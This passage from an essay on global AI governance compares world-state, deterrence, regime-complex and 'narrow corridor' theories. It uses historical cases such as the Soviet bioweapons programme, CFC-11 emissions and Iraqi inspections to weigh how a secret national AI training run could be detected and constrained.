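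Scholars disagree about what Kant rejected. Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, argues that he kept a world federation as his ideal and objected only to forcing states into it. People with no government gain from almost any state, but citizens of existing states already have some legal rights, which a forced union on the strongest power's terms could destroy. Schlegel, in *Essay on the Concept of Republicanism*, replied to Kant in 1796 that an international state need not merge its members into one.

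Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, thinks a world state would risk despotism even if every state joined voluntarily. Kant relied on public criticism to restrain rulers, but people lose interest in decisions that seem remote from their lives. A ruler with foreign rivals also needs a rich country, and so has to leave people enough freedom to trade and learn. A world ruler would have no rivals and so would lack this reason to allow freedom. Fang doubts that better technology would solve the problem, since rulers have stronger reasons to use it for control than distant citizens have to use it to participate.

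The point about remoteness applies to a global AI authority even without a world state. Few people would follow a dispute over computing thresholds, although the outcome might determine which medicines or weapons people could develop. The point about rivals applies only if one project or government gains control of everyone else.

Some of the best-known mid-twentieth-century realists, including Hans Morgenthau and Reinhold Niebuhr, regarded a world state as a desirable long-term goal. As Scheuerman (2010) explains in *The (classical) Realist vision of global reform*, they believed reformers would have to develop a "supranational society" at the same time. This condition is close to the corridor, and it rules out creating the state first and hoping that a society will follow.

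### A secret training run

The Soviet Union did something similar with biological weapons. It signed the 1972 convention banning them, which had no inspectors, and then built a secret network of laboratories that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the laboratories, defected to Britain in 1989. The American and British governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

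Deudney's theory would leave detection and punishment largely to the other major powers, which have the strongest motive to look. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, on whether rivals could deter each other from building superintelligence, casts doubt on whether the United States could stop China from tracking its AI projects. The Soviet case is a reason for caution, since American intelligence agencies had watched the country closely for decades.

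Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable rival states would probably threaten to sabotage any project they saw as an imminent danger to their survival. The threat might deter cheating, but acting on it could start a war, possibly a nuclear one, over an accusation that might be false. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist.

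A less dangerous response would be to cut off chips and spare parts, demand an inspection and suspend the limits in stages. This could work if each power preferred mutual restraint to a race and would race only if it expected the other to. Early proof that a rival was keeping its promises would then matter more than severe punishment.

A regime complex has caught at least one large violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that the Montreal Protocol bans, had been rising for several years. Campaigners found Chinese factories using it to make foam. Researchers used measuring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell.

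A secret AI project would be harder to catch in this way because a training run leaves few traces abroad, while CFC-11 drifts across borders. The foam factories were also breaking Chinese law, so the government had no great reason to protect them. If a government ran the AI project itself, an export office might notice missing chips while a scientific panel heard rumours of a new model, but nobody would have the job of putting the clues together or deciding what to do next.

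A world republic would have the simplest legal answer, because its officers could search the site and arrest the people responsible without punishing a whole country. They could do this only if the republic was stronger than the member that had broken the law. The republic's own security service might also be training the model. No foreign government would then be looking for the model, and an engineer who wanted to expose it would have no other country to flee to.

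The corridor theory draws attention to the people inside the project. Builders, engineers and power company staff would all know something, and in a country with a free press and strong unions some of them might talk. Pasechnik's case shows that one person can matter even in a dictatorship, but he had to escape first, and Soviet citizens could not have campaigned to close his laboratory. Where society cannot organise, the social pressure that the corridor theory relies on would do little against a secret project, and foreign rivals would be the main constraint.

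### What the corridor adds and what it misses

A constitution or treaty can fix the balance of power at its founding, but that balance may not last. The American states argued over their balance each time the union admitted a new member, because another free or slave state would change the votes in the Senate. Acemoglu and Robinson expect both state and society to keep building capacity, which suits a technology that changes as quickly as AI. Their other claim, that constraint also makes an authority more capable, has much weaker support above the level of the state.

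The corridor also excludes institutions that exist but cannot act, and a regime complex could look impressive while containing dozens of them. Until 1991, international inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing wrong, while Iraq was secretly trying to build a bomb and doing some of the work at one of those sites. An ineffective authority can be worse than none if its reports persuade others to stop looking. Governments responded to the failure in Iraq by drafting a 1997 agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

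According to Koenig-Archibugi, the political theorist Miriam Ronzoni argues that global institutions should bring informal power under rules, avoid concentrating power, and keep citizens active and vigilant. These three aims offer a way to compare all the ideas above. Most thinkers give priority to only one or two of them. A world republic holds the most promise for the first, while Deudney's system and a regime complex do better on the second. Acemoglu and Robinson care most about the third.

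Their diagram shows only one state, however. An AI authority would operate among several governments with armies of their own, and a change that improved its balance with society could upset the balance between those governments. Suppose the authority won the right to inspect military data centres and accepted strict review by a tribunal. The diagram would show both the authority and society gaining power. But if inspectors could enter American sites more easily than Chinese ones, the United States might see a threat and withdraw. Deudney's theory addresses this problem directly, while the corridor diagram would need at least one more axis to show it.

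The single axis for society's power hides inequality in the same way. Strong unions in Europe do not make people in a country without free associations any safer from the authority, but an average would make them look safer.

The theories differ most over exit, the ability of members to leave. Exit destroyed the American system Deudney describes, but it is routine in a regime complex. A world state would abolish it, removing both the last escape from a bad government and the easiest way to avoid a good rule. The narrow corridor theory does not address exit.

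Founders could combine these theories, because they apply to different relationships. Rules that several major powers must sign would help stop any one of them from controlling the world's chips. But they would not protect a university in Kenya if all the signatories agreed to cut it off. The university would need a tribunal that could hear its case, and organised people in the signatory countries who would make it hard for their governments to ignore the ruling.
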